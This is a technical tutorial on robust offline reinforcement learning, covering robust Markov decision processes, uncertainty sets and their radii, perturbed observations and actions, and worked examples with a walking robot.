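# Robustness to changed dynamics and perturbed inputs in offline reinforcement learning

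## The problem and the basic concepts

Offline reinforcement learning methods learn a policy, or a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without interacting with the environment that produced them. For example, engineers might have months of logs from a walking robot that record its joint angles, the motor commands, a score for forward progress, and the joint angles an instant later. They train a policy on the logs and install it on another robot of the same make, but this one has stiffer joints, a tilt sensor that reads two degrees high, or a motor that delivers four fifths of the torque it should. The logs contain no trace of the fault, and the engineers could not discover it by trying out the policy during training, because the training was offline.

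Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, list friction, mass, sensor noise and action delay among the ways a real robot can differ from the simulator used to train its policy. They cite earlier work in which policies failed dramatically after mild changes. The faults in the example are of different kinds. Stiff joints change how the body responds to a command. A biased sensor changes the input that the policy receives. A weak motor changes the policy's command before it is executed. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, divide the literature on robustness in much the same way.

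The definitions below fit changed dynamics most directly. They also fit the weak motor fairly well, since a command that always arrives at four fifths strength leads to different next states. They fit the biased sensor badly, because the harm from a wrong reading depends on how the policy reacts to it.

### Decision processes and the Bellman update

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines for finitely many states and actions. A state s describes the situation (the robot's joint angles and velocities), and an action a is something the policy can do in that state (a set of motor commands). The reward r(s, a) scores taking action a in state s. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, which depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A discount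 factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now.

A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the robot starts in s and follows π. Its Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the robot starts in s, takes any action a, and then follows π. Both depend on the transition model as well as the policy, so the same policy has different values on the old robot and the stiff one.

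If the transition model is known, a simple recursion finds the best policy. Start from any Q-function and apply the Bellman update to every state and action, over and over:

Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Qₖ(s′, b)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions b available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, assuming the robot acts optimally from then on. Each round multiplies the largest gap between any two candidate Q-functions by at most γ. The rounds therefore converge to a single Q-function, and the action with the highest Q-value in each state is optimal.

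### Fitted Q-iteration and the actions missing from the data

The engineers do not have P. They have N records of the form (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, s′ᵢ), in which each next state s′ᵢ is one draw from the nominal model, the transition probabilities that generated the dataset. Fitted Q-iteration replaces the exact update by a regression on these records. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the variant of Q-learning that solves the regression fully in every round, where the original Q-learning method takes a single gradient step. It runs as follows:

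1. Choose a class of functions, such as neural networks of a given size, and start with f₀ = 0.
2. For each record, compute a target from the current function: yᵢ = rᵢ + γ max_b fₖ(s′ᵢ, b).
3. Let fₖ₊₁ be the function in the class that minimizes the sum of squared errors (yᵢ − f(sᵢ, aᵢ))².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then act in each state by taking the action with the highest value under the last function.

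The procedure works because least squares estimates averages. Each target is noisy because it uses only one observed next state, but the targets for a given state and action average out to the right-hand side of the Bellman update.

The maximum in step 2 is the weak point because it ranges over every action at s′ᵢ, including actions that nobody took there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum selects the action with the most optimistic error, and the recursion then carries that error back into the values of earlier states. Suppose the logs never show the robot lunging from a crouch. A lunge would end in a fall worth 0, but the network extrapolates a value of 9. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring immediate rewards, the step before the crouch then gets a target of 8.1 and the step before that gets 7.3. The error persists because the logs contain no lunge from a crouch that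 could correct it.

This can happen even if the network is unbiased. Suppose two actions have the same true value, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is too high by 0.5 on average.

A learner with access to the environment would sooner or later try the lunge, fall, and correct the estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that most reinforcement learning researchers have a simulator and can generate as many trajectories as they like from the policy under study, whereas an offline analyst has a fixed log. Offline methods therefore add some form of conservatism, which means lowering value estimates where the dataset has little evidence. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) mentions two ways of doing this,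 keeping the policy close to the behavior in the logs and learning deliberately low values. Both address errors about the robot that produced the logs, but not changes to the robot such as stiff joints.

### The robust Markov decision process

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave the problem of an uncertain transition model its standard form. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model P by an uncertainty set 𝒫 of models, and scores a policy by its return under the worst of them. The objective is

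max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the expectation is over the trajectories that π and P produce together. One can read it as a game. The designer announces a policy, and an imagined opponent who has seen it picks the model that hurts it most.

Much depends on which combinations of transition probabilities the opponent may pick. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the set 𝒫 is a product of separate sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each state-action pair, so that a choice at one pair places no limit on the choice at any other. Panaganti and colleagues use sets of this type, in which 𝒫(s, a) holds every distribution within a radius ρ of the nominal one. The robust Bellman operator T then reads

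(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) max_b Q(s′, b)

It is the ordinary update with the average over next states replaced by the worst average that the set permits.

Rectangularity justifies this formula. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report that preceded the journal article, derives it by splitting the opponent's problem. The opponent minimizes the immediate reward plus everything that follows. If today's choice of distribution does not restrict tomorrow's, the worst possible future from each next state s′ has the same value however the robot arrived there. One can compute these values first, then use them to find the worst distribution today. This is dynamic programming, and most of the ordinary theory still holds: T is a contraction with factor γ, it has a single fixed point, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

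The extra computation for robust value iteration can be modest. On random problems with 500 states and ten actions, Iyengar's robust version took between 8 and 9 seconds and ordinary value iteration took a little under 5, each in about 150 iterations. These problems were small and had explicit probability tables, which can't be written out for a robot with continuous joint angles.

If the uncertainty set is unrestricted, computing the worst-case return of even one given policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may have to remember the whole past. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) recalls earlier proofs of both results and shows that, in full generality, only two types of set are compatible with dynamic programming: (s,a)-rectangular sets and the somewhat larger class of s-rectangular sets, in which the opponent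 chooses separately for each state but may link its choices across the actions in that state.

A rectangular set makes the evaluation more pessimistic because the opponent can choose the dynamics separately in each state. Joint stiffness, for example, is one physical quantity, so a knee that is stiff when the robot climbs is also stiff when it turns. With a rectangular set, the opponent can still combine a stiff knee in the states where stiffness hurts performance with a loose one in the states where looseness does, and so score the policy against a robot that could not exist.

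Iyengar illustrates the point with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and then shows its color. The chance of red is one third whatever the mix. A rectangular model, however, lets the opponent assume one mix for the announcement and another for the color. If blue may make up anything from none to two thirds of the urn, the opponent can assume for the announcement that there are no blue balls, which makes the chance of "not green" one third. It can then assume for the color that there are no green balls, which makes the chance of red, given "not green", one third as well. Iyengar's formula then gives red a worst-case chance of one ninth, which is only a third of the true chance.

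A rectangular opponent may also change the distribution at each visit to the same state, which seems too pessimistic for a robot whose joint stiffness never changes. But Iyengar proves that a stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, has the same worst-case value whether the opponent may switch or must commit to one distribution per state-action pair. The pessimism in the knee example remains, because it comes from treating different pairs as unrelated.

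Researchers introduced non-rectangular models to avoid the worst-case assessments that rectangular sets give. One of them, r-rectangularity, builds all transition probabilities from a few shared factors, and it allows dynamic programming if rewards do not depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that in this case a suitable rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case value as the r-rectangular set does, so the model does not avoid a rectangular assessment.

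### Limited data and changed deployment

The max-min objective serves two purposes in the literature, and the formulas do not reveal which one an author has in mind.

The uncertainty set was originally meant to protect against estimation error. Nilim and El Ghaoui observe that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, while estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. On this view, the data and deployment share one true model, and the uncertainty set is a confidence region around an estimate of it. Wiesemann and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, likewise use an observation history to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability.

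Such a region shrinks as data accumulate. Iyengar's version contains the distributions whose KL divergence (a measure of difference between distributions) from the estimate is at most c/(2n), where n is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the data and c depends on the confidence level and the number of states. With two possible next states and 95 percent confidence, c is about 3.84, so the radius is about 0.19 after ten observations and 0.002 after a thousand.

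Iyengar also compared the robust policy with the ordinary one on three randomly generated problems of deciding when to stop a process. At 95 percent confidence, the robust policy's return was about 15 percent lower under the estimated model, but its worst-case return was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. The worst-case comparison somewhat favors the robust policy because it uses the same set of models for which that policy is optimal, so the ratio could not have been below one. Iyengar calls the experiments preliminary.

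Panaganti and colleagues pursue the other purpose, which is to handle an environment that differs at deployment. The data come from the nominal model, but the policy will run under another model nearby, and the radius ρ specifies how far away that model may be. This radius is an input to the method, and more data does not reduce it. Nakanishi and colleagues make the same distinction within offline work. They list a method by Rigter and colleagues (2022), which uses adversarial dynamics to keep the policy away from actions outside the data, separately from methods for perturbed dynamics or inputs, such as that of Panaganti and colleagues.

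An example with two actions shows how the purposes differ. The robot must cross a gap and can take either a long stride or a short step. If it stays upright, the stride is worth 10 and the step is worth 7. A fall is worth 0 in either case.

| Action | Chance of staying upright, robot in the logs | Expected reward | Chance of staying upright, stiff joints | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 | 5 |
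| Short step | 1.0 | 7 | 0.9 | 6.3 |

For the robot recorded in the logs, the long stride is better. With only ten recorded long strides, the engineers may miss this. In about 12 percent of such datasets, six or fewer of the ten succeed, so the long stride appears to be worth 6 or less and the engineers wrongly choose the short step. The problem of limited data disappears if the dataset grows without limit and contains both actions. The estimated success rate then converges to 0.8, any confidence region shrinks to that value, and every sensible method picks the long stride.

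On the stiff robot, that policy earns 5, while the short step would have earned 6.3. The infinite dataset did not help, because every record in it came from a robot with loose joints, so it contained no information about the stiff robot's value of 0.5. Someone has to supply that value, or at least a bound on it, from knowledge of the hardware. Suppose the engineers do, and the uncertainty set contains, for each action separately, all chances between the loose and the stiff value. The worst-case returns are then 5 for the original policy and 6.3 for the short step, so the robust policy takes the short step. If the joints never stiffen, this protection reduces the return from 8 to 7.

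A method for real offline data has to handle both limited data and changed dynamics, because protecting against one does not protect against the other. A confidence region may be far too small to cover the change that the robot will meet. A large ρ does not help with the lunge that never occurs in the logs, because there is no reliable estimate of the nominal distribution there to draw a neighborhood around.

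### Why the offline version is hard

Panaganti and colleagues name three difficulties that arise when one tries to combine fitted Q-iteration with the robust Bellman operator.

The data come from one model, but the operator requires expected values under every model in the set, and the engineers cannot build and log a robot for each degree of stiffness. To estimate expected values under another model, they could weight each logged transition by the ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under the nominal one. But these importance weights often have high variance, which makes the estimates poor.

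The minimization is also over an unknown set, because the set is a neighborhood of the nominal model, which can only be estimated from samples. In a small problem with plenty of samples for every state-action pair, one could estimate the nominal probabilities, define the set around them and solve the resulting planning problem. A very large state space has too many pairs for this, and each pair would require its own minimization.

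Finally, both the minimization and the Bellman update have to be approximated. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration can use a single observed next state for each target because it estimates an average. A worst case over distributions is not an average of logged outcomes, so the learner must first approximate the solution of the minimization and then use it to build the regression targets. Errors in the minimization carry into the targets, then into the fitted Q-function, and then into the next round's minimization. The robust fitted Q-iteration of Panaganti and colleagues makes it possible to estimate the worst case from the logs by rewriting it so that its only expectation is under the nominal model.

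## Choosing the perturbations to defend against and their size

Before training, engineers have to decide what kind of disturbance the policy may meet and how large it may be. In a robust Markov decision process, these decisions define the uncertainty set. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the set's shape and size as the modeler's choices, and notes that researchers often impose extra structure to keep the problem tractable. Because that structure is chosen for convenience, engineers have to check whether the set still contains the disturbance they had in mind.

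### Changed physics

The most literal way to model stiff joints is with a family of transition models P_θ, one for each stiffness θ in a plausible range. Domain randomization trains a policy in a simulator whose physical parameters are drawn at random from such a range. In *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021) object that this method requires engineers to specify the parameters in advance and have a simulator they can alter. Some disturbances, such as wear and tear or aerodynamic effects, can be intractable to simulate.

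The logs cover only one stiffness. A ball around the nominal model can be defined without data from other stiffnesses, since it needs only a distance measure and a radius, but it only roughly approximates the set of models that different stiffnesses produce. It includes models that no stiffness produces and, with some distance measures, excludes models that a slight change in stiffness produces. Methods for linear models build the set feature by feature or replace the hard limit with a penalty.

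The transition models available to the opponent must be limited. If every model were possible, the opponent could send the robot to its worst state after any command, so the choice of command would not affect what happens next. Kuang and colleagues note that optimizing against arbitrary dynamics produces a system that does not perform.

### Perturbed observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model a faulty sensor with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary ν replaces the true state s by a reading ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The policy draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the environment moves on from s. In their experiments, B(s) is an ε-ball around the true state, in which every coordinate may be wrong by up to ε at once:

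B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i}

A partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of imperfect sensors, fixes the probability of each reading in each state, so it cannot represent a worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also lets the adversary choose readings at random, although the strongest adversary against a fixed policy is deterministic.

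For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation much like the earlier ones:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over next states. The reading ŝ appears only inside π, so a wrong reading does harm only if it changes how the policy acts.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state problem in which the adversary always shows the policy a false state. The policy that is optimal with clean readings then gets no reward, while a random policy gets some. They also prove that a randomized policy can beat every deterministic one, and that sometimes no policy based on the current reading alone is best in all states at once. Robust Markov decision processes with (s,a)-rectangular sets have neither problem.

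Perturbed readings look like changed dynamics to the policy. If the tilt sensor always reads two degrees high, a reading of 12 degrees means the robot leans 10, and the next reading follows the nominal distribution for a lean of 10, shifted up by two. This is an ordinary decision process with relabeled states, and if the bias were known, the policy could subtract it. If the error varies, a reading of 12 may come from a lean of 10 or of 14, and the reading does not show which. The next reading then depends on more than the current reading and the action. A robust Markov decision process does not describe this case, because it assumes the policy always observes the true state. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend that framework for changes in physical parameters such as mass and length.

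They also show that the loss of value is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), for ŝ in B(s). The constant is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest absolute reward, or about 19,800 times that reward when γ = 0.99. Two returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest absolute reward, so the bound is informative only if the largest distance is about 0.01 or less. The bound gives a reason to prefer policies that react smoothly to their input, but it is too loose to give a usable estimate of the loss. Smoothness alone is also not always enough, because a policy may need to take a different route when its input is perturbed. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveler who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog, the wide bridge may be the better choice.

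Hostile errors can do much more damage than random ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a conventionally trained policy on a simulated one-legged robot with ε = 0.075. Its average return was 3,168 with clean readings, 2,915 with random errors and 734 under their strongest attack. Engineers might accept this policy if they expect only noise, but not if someone could tamper with the sensor.

In these experiments, ε applies to normalized states, so sensor errors must be converted to the same units before choosing it. If normalization divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and tilt in the logs has a standard deviation of ten degrees, a bias of two degrees corresponds to ε = 0.2. A policy trained at ε = 0.075 is protected only against tilt errors of up to 0.75 degrees. If only the tilt sensor is suspect, B(s) can be narrow in every other coordinate, which avoids defending against errors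 that nobody expects.

### Perturbed actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two processes in which the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. In the probabilistic action-robust process, the policy's action a takes effect with probability 1 − α, and an adversary's action b replaces it with probability α. In the noisy action-robust process, the robot always executes the blend (1 − α)a + αb. The paper associates the probabilistic version with abrupt events, such as someone pushing the robot, and the noisy version with steady forces, such as extra weight.

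The probabilistic process is a special case of the robust Markov decision process. Averaged over the replacement, the next state follows

(1 − α) P(· | s, a) + α P(· | s, b)

If action b replaces the chosen action a with probability α, the next-state distribution changes by α times the difference between P(· | s, b) and P(· | s, a). The total variation distance between any two distributions is at most 1, so the replacement changes the transition model by at most α. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains every transition model that arises when another action replaces the chosen one with probability 0.1. The ball is larger than necessary, because it also contains transitions that no action could produce. It does not cover changes in reward, which the replacement also causes if, for example, the reward includes the energy used. Tessler and colleagues therefore include a set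 of reward functions in their equivalence.

The bound assumes a fresh draw at each step, so it does not apply to a motor that fails in one run out of ten and stays broken for the whole run. During such a run, the dynamics may lie far outside a ball of radius 0.1.

No similar bound holds for the noisy process. Even a small α changes every command slightly, and a slight change can move the next state entirely away from where it would have been. For example, if α = 0.2 and the adversary chooses zero torque, the robot executes 0.8a, exactly as it would with a motor at four fifths strength. The same α also lets the adversary add up to a fifth of full torque in either direction, which a weak motor would never do.

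A deterministic policy can be optimal under random replacement, because the adversary's contribution to the value at a state does not depend on the action the policy has just chosen. When actions are blended, however, the adversary can exploit a predictable choice, and Tessler and colleagues show that the best policy may have to randomize.

Multiplying the command models the weak motor more closely. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) scales each joint's torque by a factor 1 + δ, with a separate δ for each joint, and applies the fault with probability q. For the weak motor, δ is −0.2, so the policy must command 1.25 times the torque it wants. If the logs contain only the smaller command, a conservative method that keeps the policy close to the logged actions may prevent this correction. Ayabe and colleagues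 state that, in this case, such a method cannot generally be expected to learn the correction from clean data. This objection does not apply if the logs already contain the stronger commands in the right states.

### An opponent

An opponent that chooses its own actions can be modeled with a two-player game. In the zero-sum version, the transition model P(s′ | s, a, b) and the reward r(s, a, b) depend on the policy's action a and the opponent's action b, and the opponent tries to minimize the return that the policy is meant to maximize. Tessler and colleagues recall that, under suitable conditions and with randomized policies, such a game has the same value whether the maximization or the minimization comes first.

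If the opponent follows a fixed strategy σ(b | s), the policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process with

P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions. Offline data record one such strategy, σ₀, and the nominal model is the corresponding P_σ₀. If a new opponent's strategy differs from σ₀ by at most ρ in total variation at every state, the transition model also changes by at most ρ. An opponent that deviates from its recorded habits one time in five thus stays within radius 0.2. An opponent with an entirely new strategy may require a radius of 1, and then a ball is useless and the game model is the natural choice.

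Grand-Clément relates (s,a)-rectangular robust Markov decision processes to stochastic games with perfect information, in which the opponent responds after seeing the action, and s-rectangular ones to concurrent games, in which both sides choose at the same time. A real opponent, unlike the imagined one in a robust Markov decision process, has a limited set of moves, and a total variation ball does not account for that limit.

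Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together. In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) extend their offline method to robust Markov games, in which several players act and the transition model is uncertain. They look for a robust Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve its worst-case return if only that player changes strategy.

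### Four distances on two examples

For changed dynamics, the engineers still have to choose how to measure the distance that ρ limits. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers four common choices: total variation, chi-square, KL and Wasserstein.

Suppose a command can leave the robot upright, stumbling or fallen, and these states have values of 10, 6 and 0. The nominal probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the expected next-state value is 8.2. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the opponent can shift up to 0.2 of the probability between states. The worst case shifts all of it from upright to fallen. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 6.2.

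The KL divergence of that distribution from the nominal one is 0.161, so a KL ball of radius 0.161 just contains it. The worst case in that ball multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the state's value rises. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, an offline method built on a KL set, use a formula for the resulting value that needs only nominal expectations:

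max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log E[exp(−V(s′)/β)] − βρ }

Here the maximum is about 6.17, near β = 6.9. The KL opponent's probabilities are about 0.47, 0.24 and 0.29, so it makes both stumbles and falls more likely, whereas the total variation opponent makes only falls more likely. Robust fitted Q-iteration depends on a separate formula for total variation, which contains an expectation under the nominal model.

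Chi-square divergence sums the squared changes in probability, each divided by the nominal probability. As long as no probability reaches zero, the worst case equals the mean minus √(ρ × variance), where ρ is the radius. Here the variance is 9.96 and the smallest radius that includes the distribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) is 0.457, so the worst case is 8.2 − 2.13, or about 6.07.

Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the states are. In its simplest form, it is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Let upright, stumbling and fallen correspond to leans of 0, 10 and 40 degrees. Moving 0.2 of the probability from upright to fallen uses 0.2 × 40 = 8 degrees. But an opponent with a budget of 8 degrees can do more harm by turning every upright outcome into a stumble, which uses 7 degrees, and using the last degree to turn some stumbles into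 falls. The value then drops to 5.2.

| Distance | Definition, with nominal p₀ and changed p | Smallest radius that contains 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Worst-case value at that radius | Treatment of outcomes with nominal probability zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p − p₀\| | 0.2 | 6.2 | Possible, up to probability ρ |
| KL | Σ p log(p/p₀) | 0.161 | 6.17 | Impossible at any radius |
| Chi-square | Σ (p − p₀)²/p₀ | 0.457 | 6.07 | Impossible at any radius |
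| Wasserstein | Least average distance moved | 8 degrees | 5.2 | Possible, at a cost that grows with distance |

The first three values are close only because every outcome already occurs in the nominal model. Suppose instead that the recorded robot never fell, so a fall, worth 0, has nominal probability zero. The next state is upright, worth 10, with probability 0.8, or stumbling, worth 6, with probability 0.2, which gives a mean of 9.2. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the opponent moves 0.2 of the probability from upright to fallen, and the value drops to 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2.

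With KL, any probability on a fall makes the divergence infinite. The opponent can only make stumbles more likely, so the worst case never goes below 6. It reaches 6 at a radius of log 5, about 1.61, where the ball first contains the distribution that always stumbles. Chi-square has the same floor, which it reaches at a radius of 4. Neither divergence can represent the danger that a changed robot will fall where the recorded one never did. They suit changes that make known outcomes more or less frequent.

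With a Wasserstein radius, a nearby danger lowers the value more than a distant one. If the robot falls at a lean of 40 degrees and the radius is 2 degrees, the opponent does the most harm per degree by turning upright outcomes into stumbles, and the value is 8.4. If the robot falls at 12 degrees, only two degrees beyond a stumble, the same radius gives a value of 6.67. Total variation gives the same value for both angles.

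Continuous states make the problem with divergences worse. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) notes that a divergence ball around a discrete distribution contains no relevant continuous distributions. In robot logs, an exact combination of joint angles and torques usually occurs only once, so the data contain only one next state for it. A KL ball around that record contains nothing else. A method with a KL set therefore needs an estimated nominal distribution that spreads probability over other next states, which Cui and colleagues get by training a generative model.

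### From a physical change to a radius

The conversion requires measuring how far the change moves the next state and how much the next state varies without the change. Suppose a command brings the knee to 20 degrees on average in the logs, with roughly Gaussian variation and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. On a test bench, the stiff joint stops one degree short. If the variation stays the same, the mean shifts by half a standard deviation.

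For two Gaussians of equal spread whose means differ by z standard deviations, the total variation distance is 2Φ(z/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The KL divergence is z²/2, and the chi-square divergence is exp(z²) − 1. For the stiff knee, z is 0.5, so covering it requires a radius of about 0.197 in total variation, 0.125 in KL or 0.284 in chi-square. The Wasserstein distance is the difference in means, which is one degree for the stiff knee regardless of the spread.

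| Shift in standard deviations | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.5 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 2 | 53.6 |

For small shifts, total variation is about 0.4z. Zhang and colleagues derive the same approximation for changes in a policy's action, but their formula omits the factor of one half, so it gives twice the value. They also use the general inequality that total variation is at most √(KL/2). For the knee, this bound is 0.25, a little more than the exact 0.197. When only the KL divergence is known, the bound is a safe substitute because it never underestimates total variation.

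The required radius grows with the number of coordinates affected. Suppose a fault shifts each of 17 independent coordinates by half a standard deviation, 17 being the number of state coordinates in one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated walkers. The combined shift is about 2.06 standard deviations, which requires a radius of 0.70 in total variation or 2.1 in KL, although no single coordinate has moved more than the knee did. A radius that worked on one robot is therefore a poor guide for another with a different state description.

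The spread is easy to overestimate because the scatter around a fitted dynamics model includes measurement noise and model error as well as true randomness in the robot's motion. If noise and model error make the standard deviation appear to be 2 degrees when it is actually 1, the knee has moved by a full standard deviation, and the total variation radius should be 0.38 instead of 0.197.

A uniform ball also has the same radius for every state and action. The weak motor barely changes a gentle command but greatly changes a forceful one, so a ball that contains the fault must be large enough for the forceful commands. This makes the worst case too severe for gentle ones and can change which action the robust policy takes. In the earlier example of the gap, where each action had its own set, the robust policy took the short step. Stiff joints lowered the chance of staying upright by 0.3 for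 the stride and 0.1 for the step, so the smallest uniform total variation ball that contains both changes has radius 0.3. Its worst-case values are 10 × 0.5 = 5 for the stride and 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 for the step, so the robust policy now takes the stride. The guarantee of at least 5 is correct, but the step is worth 6.3 on the stiff robot. The ball undervalues the step because it allows the chance of staying upright to fall by 0.3, while stiff joints lower it by only 0.1.

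### Deterministic simulators and Wasserstein sets

The conversion fails when the next state has no randomness. Physics simulators often compute the next state from equations of motion, so the same state and command always give the same result. If the knee reaches exactly 20 degrees in the nominal simulator and 19.99 after a small change in friction, the two distributions share no outcome. Their total variation distance is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite, just as they would be if the friction change moved the knee by 15 degrees. Any parameter change that moves the next state at all therefore lies outside every total variation ball with a radius below 1, and outside every KL ball.

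In a deterministic simulator, a total variation guarantee at radius 0.5 does not cover even a one percent change in friction if the change alters the motion. One can add artificial noise to the nominal model, as Zhang and colleagues do for deterministic policies when they compare action distributions, but the radius needed to cover a given change then depends on the noise. A shift of 0.5 degrees produces a total variation distance of 0.197 with added noise of one degree, and of 0.99 with noise of a tenth of a degree.

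A policy trained with a total variation ball may still do well after the change. Its robust value remains a valid lower bound if, in every state, the next state under the new physics is worth at least as much, by the robust value function, as the worst case in the ball. Suppose friction moves the robot from a next state worth 10 to one worth 9.5. A total variation ball of radius 0.2 with a fail state worth 0 already assumes a value of 8, so the bound still holds. If friction moves the robot to a state worth 3 instead, the bound no longer holds. Good test results in a deterministic simulator can therefore come from general caution and do not show that the ball contained the tested model. Which changes are safe depends on the values of the states the robot reaches as well as on the radius.

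Wasserstein sets can handle small deterministic changes. The Wasserstein distance between two certain outcomes is the distance between the two states, so a change from 20 to 19.99 degrees needs a radius of only 0.01 degrees. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this distance mainly because it remains well defined when two distributions share no outcomes. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust Markov decision processes, describes it as a good substitute where divergences restrict the model.

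The method has costs. Kuang and colleagues give the worst-case next-state value in a form that uses only nominal samples. For the simplest Wasserstein distance it reads

max over λ ≥ 0 of E[ min over s′ of { V(s′) + λ(d(s′, s̃) − ε) } ]

where s̃ is a next state from the nominal model, d the distance between states, ε the radius and λ a price per unit of distance. For each record, the learner has to search the state space for a nearby state of low value. With a neural network for V this is a separate, generally non-convex optimization. Kuang and colleagues therefore replace it with a search in a small ball around the observed next state, and approximate that search with the gradient of the value function. The replacement is exact if the nominal and the perturbed transitions are all deterministic, but not in general. If the perturbed transitions may be random, a Wasserstein ball of one degree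 also includes a one-in-forty chance of a 40-degree fall.

With offline data, the search can leave the recorded states and reach states where the estimated values are unreliable. A minimum then tends to select underestimates, just as the maximum in fitted Q-iteration selects overestimates. The engineers also have to choose d. Whether one degree of lean should count as much as one degree per second of rotation depends on the robot, and rescaling a coordinate changes which faults the set contains.

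### Matching the disturbance to a model

| Expected disturbance | Formal model | Size to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes become more or less frequent | Robust Markov decision process with a KL or chi-square set | Divergence from the nominal probabilities |
| A new outcome may occur, such as a fall | Robust Markov decision process with a total variation set | Largest probability that may move at each step |
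| Mass, friction or stiffness shifts the next state, with little randomness | Robust Markov decision process with a Wasserstein set | Largest shift, in a stated unit of distance |
| A sensor is noisy, biased or open to tampering | State-adversarial Markov decision process | Largest error ε for each sensor |
| Commands occasionally fail, or the robot receives a push | Probabilistic action-robust process | Probability α of replacement at each step |
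| A steady force or a weak motor alters every command | Noisy action-robust process, or a multiplicative fault | Blending weight α, or a range of δ for each motor |
| Another player may change its strategy | Two-player game, or a robust Markov game if the physics may change too | The moves open to the opponent |

If the system executes the wrong action with probability α and its dynamics also change by at most ρ in total variation, a ball of radius ρ + α contains the resulting transition models. Sensor errors are harder to include in this sum because their effect depends on the policy.

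### Signs of a radius set too small or too large

Robust training with too small a radius has almost no effect. In the control experiments of *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025), the robust controller was the same as the ordinary one when the radius was small enough, and its average cost fell as the radius increased toward a best value. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern with data from a simulated hopping robot. It compared radii from 1 to 50, on a scale specific to its method, under three levels of test noise. A small radius was enough at the lowest level, 0.05. At 0.2, a radius of 1 performed poorly, and radii such as 20 or 50 restored performance. If a larger radius helps under the expected disturbance, the original one was probably too small. Engineers can get an earlier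 warning, without a test, if the distance they calculate for a known fault exceeds ρ.

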